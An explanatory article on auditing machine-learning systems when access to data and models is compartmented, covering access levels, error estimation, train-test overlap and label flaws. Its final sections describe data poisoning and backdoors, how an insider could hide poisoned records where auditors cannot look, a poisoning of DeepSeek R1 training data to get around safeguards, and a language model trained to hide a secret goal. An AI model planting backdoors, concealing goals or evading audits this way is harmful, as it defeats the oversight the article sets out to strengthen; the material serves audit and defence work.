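# Auditing machine-learning systems when access to their data and models is restricted

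## Audits, access controls and compartments

A machine-learning system is software that learns part of its behaviour from examples, instead of following only rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals to help with diagnoses, and governments to decide which cases to examine more closely. Developers collect and clean data, train a model on it, test the result and deploy it. Anyone checking whether the system is sound may need evidence from each of those stages, but the organisation that owns it usually shows outsiders only some of that evidence, and often limits what its own employees can see too.

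### What an auditor might ask to see

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe the usual training procedure in *SoK*, a survey of how to govern machine learning. The training software takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them (the loss, $L$) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error: $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the shift. It then repeats this with another batch. Because every batch influences the same weights, nobody can tell which record caused which behaviour just by inspecting the finished weights.

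Auditors also have reason to ask for the training data, where they can find wrong labels, missing groups and material that nobody should have collected. But the data do not determine how the model behaves. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, gives the example of a hiring system, where the same dataset can produce a discriminatory model or a fair one depending on what the developer does with it. The paper makes the same point about the training procedure, meaning the type of model, the goal it optimises and the checks along the way. An auditor who sees the code and the procedure can catch a badly chosen goal or a skipped check, but cannot deduce the final model from them.

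The weights determine what the model does. An auditor who has them can run the model, watch its internal activity and retrain it to see what it is capable of. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. An auditor can compare checkpoints to find out roughly when a behaviour appeared, which narrows the search for its cause.

Auditors can also learn from records and staff. The developer's own test results show which problems it looked for, so an auditor can spend limited time on the others. Deployment logs record what the system did with real inputs, including uses that nobody planned for. Staff can explain why they made a choice and whether colleagues follow the written procedure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, lists dozens of such sources, many of them unrelated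 to software, such as board minutes, approval emails, organisation charts and casual conversations with employees.

### What makes an assessment an audit

An audit assesses a system against stated expectations so that someone can be held to account. The expectations may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own promises. Testing is narrower, because a tester runs the system and measures what it does, but need not say what result would be good enough or who must answer for a bad one. Monitoring means watching a system continuously while people use it. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find ways of making it fail. An auditor may use all three. Brundage and colleagues point out that monitoring after an audit can reveal a change that makes the auditor's conclusion out of date.

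An auditor has to fix the criterion a system is expected to meet before auditing it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants because it wrongly marked them as likely reoffenders more often than it did white defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in each group. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, so more data would not have ended the argument.

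Auditors also differ in whom they answer to. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the organisation; external auditors, whom the organisation hires; and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. Other writers use "third-party" for any outsider, paid or not. Audits can examine what a system has already done or how it would behave in situations that have not yet come up.

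### Access controls and compartments

An access control is a rule, enforced by people or software, on who may read, change or run something. The US Committee on National Security Systems' *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* describes access control as a process of granting or denying specific requests. Permission for one request does not necessarily cover another. An engineer may be allowed to run a model but not to copy its weights, and a rule about who may read a dataset does not by itself limit who may change it.

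A compartment is a body of data or work open only to named people, whatever their general rank or clearance. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it a "nonhierarchical grouping" in its glossary and says it controls access more finely than classification levels can. Levels such as Secret and Top Secret are ranked, and a person cleared for one level may in principle see material at the levels below it. With a compartment, a junior analyst on the list may see material that a senior official with a higher clearance may not, if the official isn't on the list.

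Under US Executive Order 13526, a person needs a clearance (a favourable decision on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information before seeing classified material. A job title meets none of these requirements, and even former holders of senior posts need a written waiver to read old files without a current need to know. Intelligence agencies divide access further. Under an earlier version of *ICD 906*, a directive on tightly held programmes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, admission to a control system did not automatically bring admission to the compartments and sub-compartments beneath it. *ICD 906 Controlled Access Programs* has since replaced that version.

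These limits can also apply to overseers. Executive Order 13526 lets a few top officials set up special access programs for information under exceptional threat. The Information Security Oversight Office has a right to access these programs, but the head of the agency may restrict that access to the office's director and one other employee, or, for the most sensitive programs, to the director alone. One or two people can confirm that a program exists and follows the rules on secrecy, but they probably couldn't check a large dataset record by record.

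Companies have no clearances in this legal sense, but they restrict access in similar ways, with passwords, project lists and locked rooms. Internal audit departments are supposed to be exempt from these restrictions. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe internal audit as a function that reports directly to the board and is designed to have unrestricted access to internal information. They add that deeper technical access improves audits but also increases security risk, so in practice access has to be negotiated.

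### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

Writers on AI audits distinguish several kinds of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from the literature on security and software testing, and adds "outside-the-box". Black-box access is permission only to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Cen and colleagues compare it to crash-testing a car without opening the bonnet. White-box access is permission to inspect the model's weights and internal activity and to run experiments on them, including further training. Grey-box access falls between the two and varies in degree. The auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, but not all of it. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including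 training data, code, documents, logs and staff.

Outside-the-box access is better treated as a separate permission than as the level above white-box access. An auditor may have all of a model's weights but none of its training records, or all the records but no permission to run the model. The term "white-box access" can mislead because Brundage and colleagues use it to include training data, whereas Casper and colleagues treat the two separately. The narrower sense is more useful where data are held in compartments, because an organisation can then give an auditor access to the model but not to the data.

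An auditor's level of access usually depends on their relationship to the organization being audited. In a table of typical arrangements, Vadlamani and colleagues list white-box access for internal teams, grey-box access for trusted outside auditors, something between the two for regulators, and black-box access for independent researchers and ordinary users. These differences probably affect who does the auditing. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI components built into larger systems, found that nearly 75% of the audits it covered were internal, and suggests that insiders do so much of the auditing because they already have access. Researchers disagree about how much access is enough. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit, while Casper and colleagues hold that it is too little for a rigorous one.

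### Accidental error and adversarial manipulation

The faults an auditor looks for are either accidental or deliberate. Accidental errors include wrong labels, missing groups and flawed tests. Chandrasekaran and colleagues add two less obvious examples. The world can change after training, so that old patterns no longer hold, and a model can memorise a credit card number from its training data and later repeat it to a stranger. In adversarial manipulation, someone deliberately alters the data, the model or the evidence shown to an auditor. Its best-known forms are data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data to change what the model learns, and the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition.

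Casper and colleagues cite studies by Birhane and colleagues and by Thiel that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content in widely used training datasets. The content had been included unintentionally, and other users of the data had overlooked it. The researchers could find it because they could read the data.

Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's "dieselgate" as an example of a manipulated test. The company deliberately fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then, so the cars passed in the laboratory but polluted far more on the road. The software involved no machine learning, but a model with a backdoor is hard to test for the same reason, because its behaviour depends on a condition that the tester does not know about.

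Accidental errors and deliberate tampering can leave identical faults in the data, such as a wrong label, but an auditor should expect to find them in different places. Accidental errors are not deliberately hidden, so searching the part of the system the auditor can see gives at least some idea of how common they are. Someone who wants to tamper with the system and knows which compartment the auditor cannot enter has a strong reason to tamper there.

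### Why organisations restrict access

Organisations have good reasons to restrict access, and the most obvious is the risk that someone will steal the weights. Anyone who copies the weights file has the model without paying to train it, and without the filters and usage limits that the developer placed around it. Casper and colleagues note that further training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo the safety measures built into a language model, so a stolen model is a danger to the public as well as a loss to its owner. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), people can use even black-box access to work out characteristics of a model, extract its training data, train a rival on its answers, or find ways around its safeguards. Cen and colleagues suggest capping the number of an auditor's queries for this reason.

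Trade secrets extend well beyond model weights. Of the kinds of access that Cen and colleagues compare, access to the training procedure is the most likely to reveal intellectual property, because it shows a competitor how to repeat the work. Companies also fear that their own employees will take trade secrets. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, reported OpenAI's allegation that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched it to Apple. The files concerned hardware, and the allegation is only OpenAI's account.

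Privacy law restricts access to protect the people described in the data, who rarely had any say in who would read it. Cen and Alur note that EU regulators handling personal data must themselves follow the principles of necessity and proportionality in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Even a public authority therefore cannot ask for everything in case it proves useful. Models sometimes memorise records, so restricting access to the dataset may not be enough to protect the people in it.

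Official secrecy protects sources, methods and operations that an enemy could exploit. Companies practice a milder form of it. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse their models to make chemical or biological weapons, because publishing those details would help people who want to make such weapons.

Finally, anyone with access might abuse it. In October 2026, the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a criminal charge against an OpenAI employee over a hidden recording device. Ifeng reported in November 2026 that the accused had pleaded not guilty. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter controls on what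 employees can access.

An auditor could carry a company's know-how to a competitor, but Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely to do so, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Some motives for secrecy are also less respectable than others. Besides trade secrets, Cen and colleagues mention that a company that opens its systems invites scrutiny of its practices. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* adds that many industries have intellectual property to protect and still let auditors in. That seems a fair answer to a company that refuses all audits, but it doesn't settle which records a particular auditor should see.

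### A model trained across three compartments

Suppose a government agency trains a model to give people risk scores, using 1,000,000 records kept in three compartments. Compartment A holds 600,000 records, B holds 300,000 and C holds 100,000. The agency's auditor has a high enough clearance for all three but is on the access lists for only A and B.

The auditor can therefore read 900,000 records, or 90% of the data. In A and B, the auditor can check labels, count who is missing and compare records with their sources. But the training software used all three compartments, so the records in C helped to set the same weights. The agency also didn't choose the records in C at random. They may come from a different source or concern a different group of people, so an error rate measured in A and B may not hold there.

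An auditor with permission to query the model could see how it scores the people whose data is in compartments A and B, but someone with access to compartment C would have to run the test for the people in C. Inspecting the weights might reveal more, but the agency could object that the model may have memorised some of the data in C.

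## Finding accidental errors when data is split into compartments

### A group the auditor cannot see

The auditor in the example above can read compartments A and B, which hold 900,000 records, but not compartment C, which holds 100,000. Suppose the model gives the wrong score to 2% of the people in A and B and to 20% of the people in C. That makes 18,000 errors in A and B and 20,000 in C, so more than half of the errors are in the compartment the auditor can't read. The auditor measures an error rate of 2%, but the true rate is 38,000 in 1,000,000, or 3.8%.

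Checking more records from A and B does not help the auditor estimate the error rate for the whole agency. The margin of error accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, and the sample cannot include records from C. If the auditor checks 1,000 random records from A and B, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. It shrinks to about 0.09 points with 100,000 records and to zero with all 900,000. The auditor then knows that the rate in A and B is exactly 2%, but still does not know the rate in C.

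The auditor can still put bounds on the overall error rate. If $x$ is the error rate in C, the overall rate is $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times x$. The auditor knows only that $x$ is between 0% and 100%, so the overall rate is between 1.8% and 11.8%. The width of that range, 10 percentage points, is C's share of the records. If C held 40% of the records, the range would be 40 points wide and hardly worth reporting.

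C is not a random sample of the agency's records, so the auditor cannot safely narrow the range by assuming that C resembles A and B. Even a little evidence from C is much more useful than that assumption. If someone with access to C checked 500 random records there and found 100 errors, the auditor could estimate C's error rate at 20%, give or take 3.5 points. Because the auditor has already checked A and B in full, they could then estimate the overall rate at 3.8%, give or take 0.35 points. Both estimates depend on the auditor being able to trust whoever checked the records in C.

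Even the correct overall rate would be little use to the people in C, who have a one in five chance of a wrong score. To find out whether a system treats some people worse than others, an auditor has to compare groups, which takes more data.

### What data auditors need to compare groups

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, simulated audits to see which limits on data harm an audit most. It used two public datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and the audited model predicts who will reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and the audited model predicts who has public health insurance. In both cases the simulated auditor looked for racial disparities.

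The researchers trained each model on 70% of the records, kept 30% for the auditor, and repeated this with 100 random splits. They measured the gap between the groups using the complete audit data, with a 95% confidence interval. Then they removed or altered some of the data and counted how many of the new estimates still fell inside that interval.

They did this for three kinds of access. In the most restricted, the auditor got only counts of the model's right and wrong decisions for each group. In another, the auditor got individual records and the model's predictions. In the last, the auditor got individual records and a description of the model's type and settings, but no predictions, so the auditor had to train a copy of the model.

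The counts worked well for this narrow task. The researchers added random noise to them to protect individuals, a method called differential privacy. With the full audit set and a moderate amount of noise, nearly all the estimates fell inside the interval. In a real case in 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only counts to examine the Dutch tax administration's algorithm for detecting childcare allowance fraud, and its analysis served in court as evidence of indirect discrimination. But an auditor with only counts cannot look for the cause of a gap or compare groups that nobody counted.

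Audits of individual records went wrong more easily. When the researchers cut the sample by 70%, an average of only 68% of estimates stayed inside the interval. In the parole data, the model flagged Black people as future reoffenders at a rate 7 percentage points higher than white people. But over 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a gap in the opposite direction.

Even small gaps in the records made the estimates less reliable. When the researchers deleted 1% of the values in the model's five most important inputs, for the disadvantaged group only, the share of estimates inside the interval fell to 72% for auditors who had the model's predictions and to 25% for those who had to train a copy. Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones, gave the worst results. With data from one generator, PrivBayes, a strongly biased model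 looked as fair as a nearly fair one.

These simulations were easier for the auditor than most real audits. The auditor always knew each person's race and what had actually happened to them. The smaller samples were also random, so the estimates varied more but the typical estimate stayed about right. A closed compartment removes a whole kind of record, which can bias the estimate, so the results for small samples are probably too optimistic for a case like the agency's. The researchers also created the strongest disparities themselves, by reassigning people to groups.

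*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a plain-language summary by the same researchers, advises taking an audit seriously if it finds a disparity, even if its data were imperfect, because incomplete data usually make disparities look smaller. Most of their results support this, but when the model treated the two groups alike, values missing from one group's records made the model look biased.

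### Test records that are also in the training data

Developers test a model on records that were not in its training data, because a model can do well on familiar records by memorising them. If some of the test records were also in the training data, the test overstates how well the model performs on new records. Someone has to compare the two sets to rule this out, but in an organisation that splits its data into compartments, there may be nobody with permission to read both.

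Suppose the agency tests its model on 10,000 records, 3,000 of which are also in compartment C under different reference numbers. The model errs on 10% of people it has not seen before and on none of those it has memorised, so it makes 700 errors and the testers report an error rate of 7% instead of 10%. They have no reason to doubt this figure, and the staff of C never see the test.

In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) examined how 30 language model developers handle overlap between training and test data. By September 2024, only nine had released their training data or published adequate figures on overlap. The paper also describes how OpenAI reported strong results for its GPT-4 model on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. Others later showed that the model solved ten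 out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones they tried.

As that case shows, outsiders can sometimes detect overlap without seeing the training data. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more systematic test. A model guesses the next word at chosen points in a document, once with the document alone and once with similar documents placed before it. The similar documents tend to improve the guesses if the text is new to the model and worsen them if the model has memorised it.

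They tried this on 11 models whose training data are known. The test reached an average AUC of 0.952, meaning it scored a dataset from the training data higher than an unseen one about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a strong result for black-box access, but Lau and colleagues describe their audits of commercial models as mainly exploratory.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that *LLM Dataset Inference*, an established method, can still work on small test sets, but only if the auditor has similar material that the model has certainly not seen. An auditor who cannot read the training data can be sure of this only for material written after training ended. *The Reliability Gap* also reports that detection gets worse for specialised data added late in training, such as medical questions. These tests can therefore give an auditor grounds for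 suspicion, but comparing the training and test sets directly is still the better check.

### Labels that only the data's owners can recognise as wrong

Training and test data usually come with labels, which record the answer the model should give. If a label is wrong, a model loses marks for answering correctly. Overlap between training and test data can hide this kind of error, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that many companies used to compare their models. Each task has automatic tests that determine whether a solution counts as correct.

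OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's review of 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently. At least six software engineers looked at each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the tasks. One test, for example, required a function with a particular name that the task description did not mention.

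OpenAI had become suspicious because its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. It then probed three leading models, and all three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. A model that had memorized the original solution could pass a faulty test that a good programmer would fail. Three experts with full access had checked every task in 2024, but these flaws remained.

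Wrong labels are harder to find when recognizing them requires knowing how people made the records. Suppose the caseworkers in compartment C write "confirmed" whenever they close a case, whatever they concluded. An auditor who received only the labels would notice nothing odd, but any of the caseworkers could quickly explain that "confirmed" only means the case was closed.

Something similar happened with Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, kept the model's workings proprietary. Hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

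Wong, Otles and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed Epic's labels. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also an input to the model, so it could get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor had already begun to treat. When the Michigan team removed scores recorded after the clinician intervened, the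 AUC fell.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and time its onset. The dispute is therefore partly about the criterion, like the one over COMPAS. But hospitals buy such tools to catch cases that their doctors would miss, and the Michigan definition seems better for that purpose.

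The Michigan team could discover that Epic's model performed poorly without Epic's training data, because the team had the model's scores and its own patients' records. To explain the poor performance, however, it had to know how Epic had made the labels.

### The sepsis model since 2021

Epic's training data also came from a limited group of hospitals. Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic used more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems, recorded between 2013 and 2015. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later research that found the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83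 in outside tests of the first model.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, this time largely in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The new version performed better than the old one at every site.

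There are still reasons for caution. When the researchers set the alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. That excluded 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The AUC therefore doesn't measure how well the model works for a sizeable group of the patients it is meant to help. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

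The four health systems each ran the same analysis on their own patient records and shared only the results, which the researchers pooled. The agency with three compartments could do the same by having staff in C run the auditor's test and pass on only the error counts. Staff in all three compartments would first need to agree on what counts as an error, since the pooled results would otherwise mean little.

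### Changes that only one team can see

An audit can also go out of date because the incoming data change. Suppose the error rate in C is 5%, which makes the overall rate 2.3%. Then the office that supplies C's records introduces a new form that records a blank income field as zero. The model treats people who left the field blank as having no income, and the error rate in C rises to 20%. The overall rate rises to 3.8%, while every figure from A and B stays the same. C's staff know about the new form but may not know that it matters to the model, and nobody has told the people who maintain the model, who would know.

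*A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a related problem at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In August and September 2025, three faults made Claude's answers worse. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and two days later, in the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of requests.

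Complaints rose on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the traffic change. Some users got bad answers while others noticed nothing, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy and security controls also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, which kept them from examining the exchanges they needed to find the faults. Anthropic also admits that its tests did not detect the decline and that it had relied too much on noisy measurements. It promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system and to build debugging tools that protect users' privacy.

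Three other faults later affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ (2026) reported that the company's internal tests and its employees' own use of the product had missed all three. Staff may not see what customers experience, even when no rule restricts staff access to that information.

### Why the same data can yield different models

If the agency later lets the auditor read all of C, the auditor can look for missing groups, wrong labels and overlap with the test records, but still cannot tell from the data how the model will behave.

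One reason is that training involves chance. The software typically starts with random weights and processes the examples in random order, and many different sets of weights can fit the same examples about equally well. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) cites an experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, who trained models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes these chance choices. The models did about equally well on data like their training data but varied widely on a new kind of data. So the agency could have two models that perform equally well in A and B but treat new people from C quite differently.

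Equally accurate models can also disagree about people in familiar data, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) calls predictive multiplicity. If two models sort the 900,000 people in A and B into high and low risk, each with an error rate of 2%, each is wrong about 18,000 people. If these are entirely different people, the models disagree about 36,000, which cannot be inferred from their error rates. In medicine, according to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), one model might rate a patient as low risk and another as high risk, so the choice of model decides whether the patient goes to intensive care. The paper finds that it helps to combine several models and have them give no answer when they disagree.

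Developers' choices can also cause errors. Cen and Alur recall that around 2017 Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with access only to users' posts and clicks could not have found the weighting.

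If an auditor can't get the model, the best alternative may be to train a copy, as in the Oxford simulations. The copies gave reliable estimates of the gaps between groups if the auditor knew the model's type and settings and had enough complete records. For the parole data, the auditor needed about 160% more records than usual. The reliability of these estimates is consistent with the research on multiplicity, because two models can have similar averages for each group and still disagree about many individuals. An auditor could reasonably use a copy to check for racial disparities, but not to tell a particular person whether the agency's model had scored them correctly.

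## Finding poisoned data, backdoors and insider tampering

The faults in compartment C have so far been accidents. Now suppose that one of C's maintainers alters some of the training records to make the agency's model give certain people low risk scores.

### Why planted faults are hard to find

Accidental errors tend to repeat. The new form that turned blank incomes into zeros affected everyone who left the field blank, and the caseworkers who wrote "confirmed" did so every time they closed a case. An insider who wants to avoid notice has reason to alter as few records as possible. Changing 250 correct labels out of 1,000,000 raises the share of wrong labels by only 0.025 percentage points. If an auditor checks 1,000 records and finds about 2% of the labels wrong, the margin of error is nearly one percentage point, which is too large to detect the change.

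Testing the model may not reveal a backdoor. If the trigger is a combination of entries that hardly ever occurs in real cases, the agency's test records probably won't include it, and the model will do as well on them as a clean model would. The auditor can't simply try every combination either, because even a form with just 20 yes-or-no questions can be filled in more than a million ways.

The altered records may also look normal. A careful reviewer can often spot an accidental labelling error because it contradicts the rest of the record, but an insider who knows what reviewers look for can avoid such contradictions. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from secret modification, cites an experiment in which an AI reviewer failed to filter out poisoned examples even though it had a full description of the attack and the resulting behaviour.

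Banerjee and Aarne also describe a case from outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. Outsiders can reach public text like this, but the data that companies later use to refine a model's behaviour come mostly from private sources, so tampering with them usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that companies may check these private data less carefully because they expect strangers to attack public data and underestimate the risk from their own staff.

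### How few poisoned documents can be enough

Earlier studies of poisoned language models assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, large models would be fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could supply. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights).

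The researchers tried to plant a fairly harmless backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether the backdoor worked.

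Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more poisoned documents. They also did not check whether the backdoors survive the later training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. When they continued training on clean text alone, a similar backdoor gradually weakened. The leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, so the figure of 250 may be wrong for other models and behaviours. For an auditor, it matters more that the number did not grow with the dataset, because a sample of fixed size is then less likely to include a poisoned document as the dataset grows.

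### What a random sample can catch

Nobody knows how many altered records it would take to put a backdoor in the agency's model, because it is not a language model and its records are much shorter than documents. Assuming 250, the figure from Souly and colleagues, still gives a rough idea of the auditor's chances.

Suppose the 250 poisoned records are spread evenly among the 1,000,000, and the auditor draws 10,000 records at random. Each poisoned record has a 1 in 100 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all 250 is $0.99^{250}$, or about 8%, and the chance that it contains at least one is about 92%. The auditor can draw only from A and B, but this hardly changes the result because about 225 of the poisoned records are there.

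But the reviewers also have to recognise a poisoned record when they read it. If they recognise one in ten, each poisoned record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being both in the sample and recognised. The chance of detecting at least one is then $1 - 0.999^{250}$, or about 22%. To raise it to 95%, the auditor would need a sample of about 119,000 records.

Even 22% may be optimistic, because it is calculated as if reviewers had a separate one-in-ten chance of spotting each poisoned record they read. An insider would probably disguise all 250 similarly, so reviewers who miss one are likely to miss the others. If there is a one-in-ten chance that reviewers can recognize the disguise at all, the chance of detection is about 9%, and reading every record would raise it only to 10%. If reviewers also wrongly flag 1% of the normal records they read, they will have about 100 to investigate, and most likely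 none of those will be poisoned.

If all 250 poisoned records are in C, an auditor who can read only A and B has no chance of finding one, however many records they read. An insider who works in C and knows the access lists can arrange this. But concentrating the poisoned records in C also makes them easier to find for an independent reviewer who has access to it. If that reviewer drew 10,000 of C's 100,000 records at random and recognised one in ten of the poisoned records they read, they would have about a 92% chance of detecting at least one.

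Sampling works much less well on the huge datasets used to train language models. If the agency had 100 million records instead of one million, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 2.5% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned records, and reviewers might still fail to recognise one.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an auditor who finds nothing in the data can also miss a backdoor when examining the model. In their example, a bank hires a contractor to train a model that decides on loans. The model passes the bank's accuracy tests, but the contractor keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can work out a tiny change to a loan application, such as to the last digits of the amount, that will make the model approve it.

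Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a contractor can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient black-box test will find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The backdoor works like a check for a digital signature. Only someone with the key can produce an input that passes, and every other input gets the original model's answer. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, as does much of everyday computer security.

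For some simple kinds of model, an auditor cannot efficiently tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with the weights and all the training data. In this case the contractor uses the right data and follows the right procedure, but tampers only with the random numbers used in training. An auditor could read every record in all three compartments and find nothing, because the tampering leaves the records unchanged. The proof of this result assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe.

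These proofs show that such backdoors are possible, but they give no reason to think that any particular model has one. The white-box proof covers only models much simpler than today's language models, though later work, including *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), has extended similar results to other networks. The contractor also controls all of training, so they have much more power than someone in C who can only alter records. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoned data would probably leave traces an auditor could detect.

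Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers the case where this weaker attacker can influence the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. Training must then learn from those examples to tell inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. Kaneko proves that a defender who knows the training procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises the trigger about equally well. A trigger too complicated for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too complicated for the attacker to plant.

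But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists is unlikely to have any. Kaneko notes that in practice these examples come from red-teaming or from investigations after something has gone wrong. Such an investigation is probably much easier if the organisation has kept its training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider defences that work without finding the backdoor. The bank could train the model a little further to try to break the backdoor, but they prove that one based on signatures can survive this. It could add random noise to every application, but this masks the key-holder's tiny changes only if the bank knows roughly how large they are. Or it could require proof that the contractor ran the agreed training procedure with random numbers that the contractor did not choose. This would work against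 a contractor who only supplies computing power, but it is much harder to apply to one hired to decide how to train the model.

### Auditing games

Researchers can test how well audits work by planting a fault and seeing whether auditors find it, which they call an auditing game. Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). A red team trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and keep it secret, and four teams of researchers who did not know the goal investigated the model. Three teams found it. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data.

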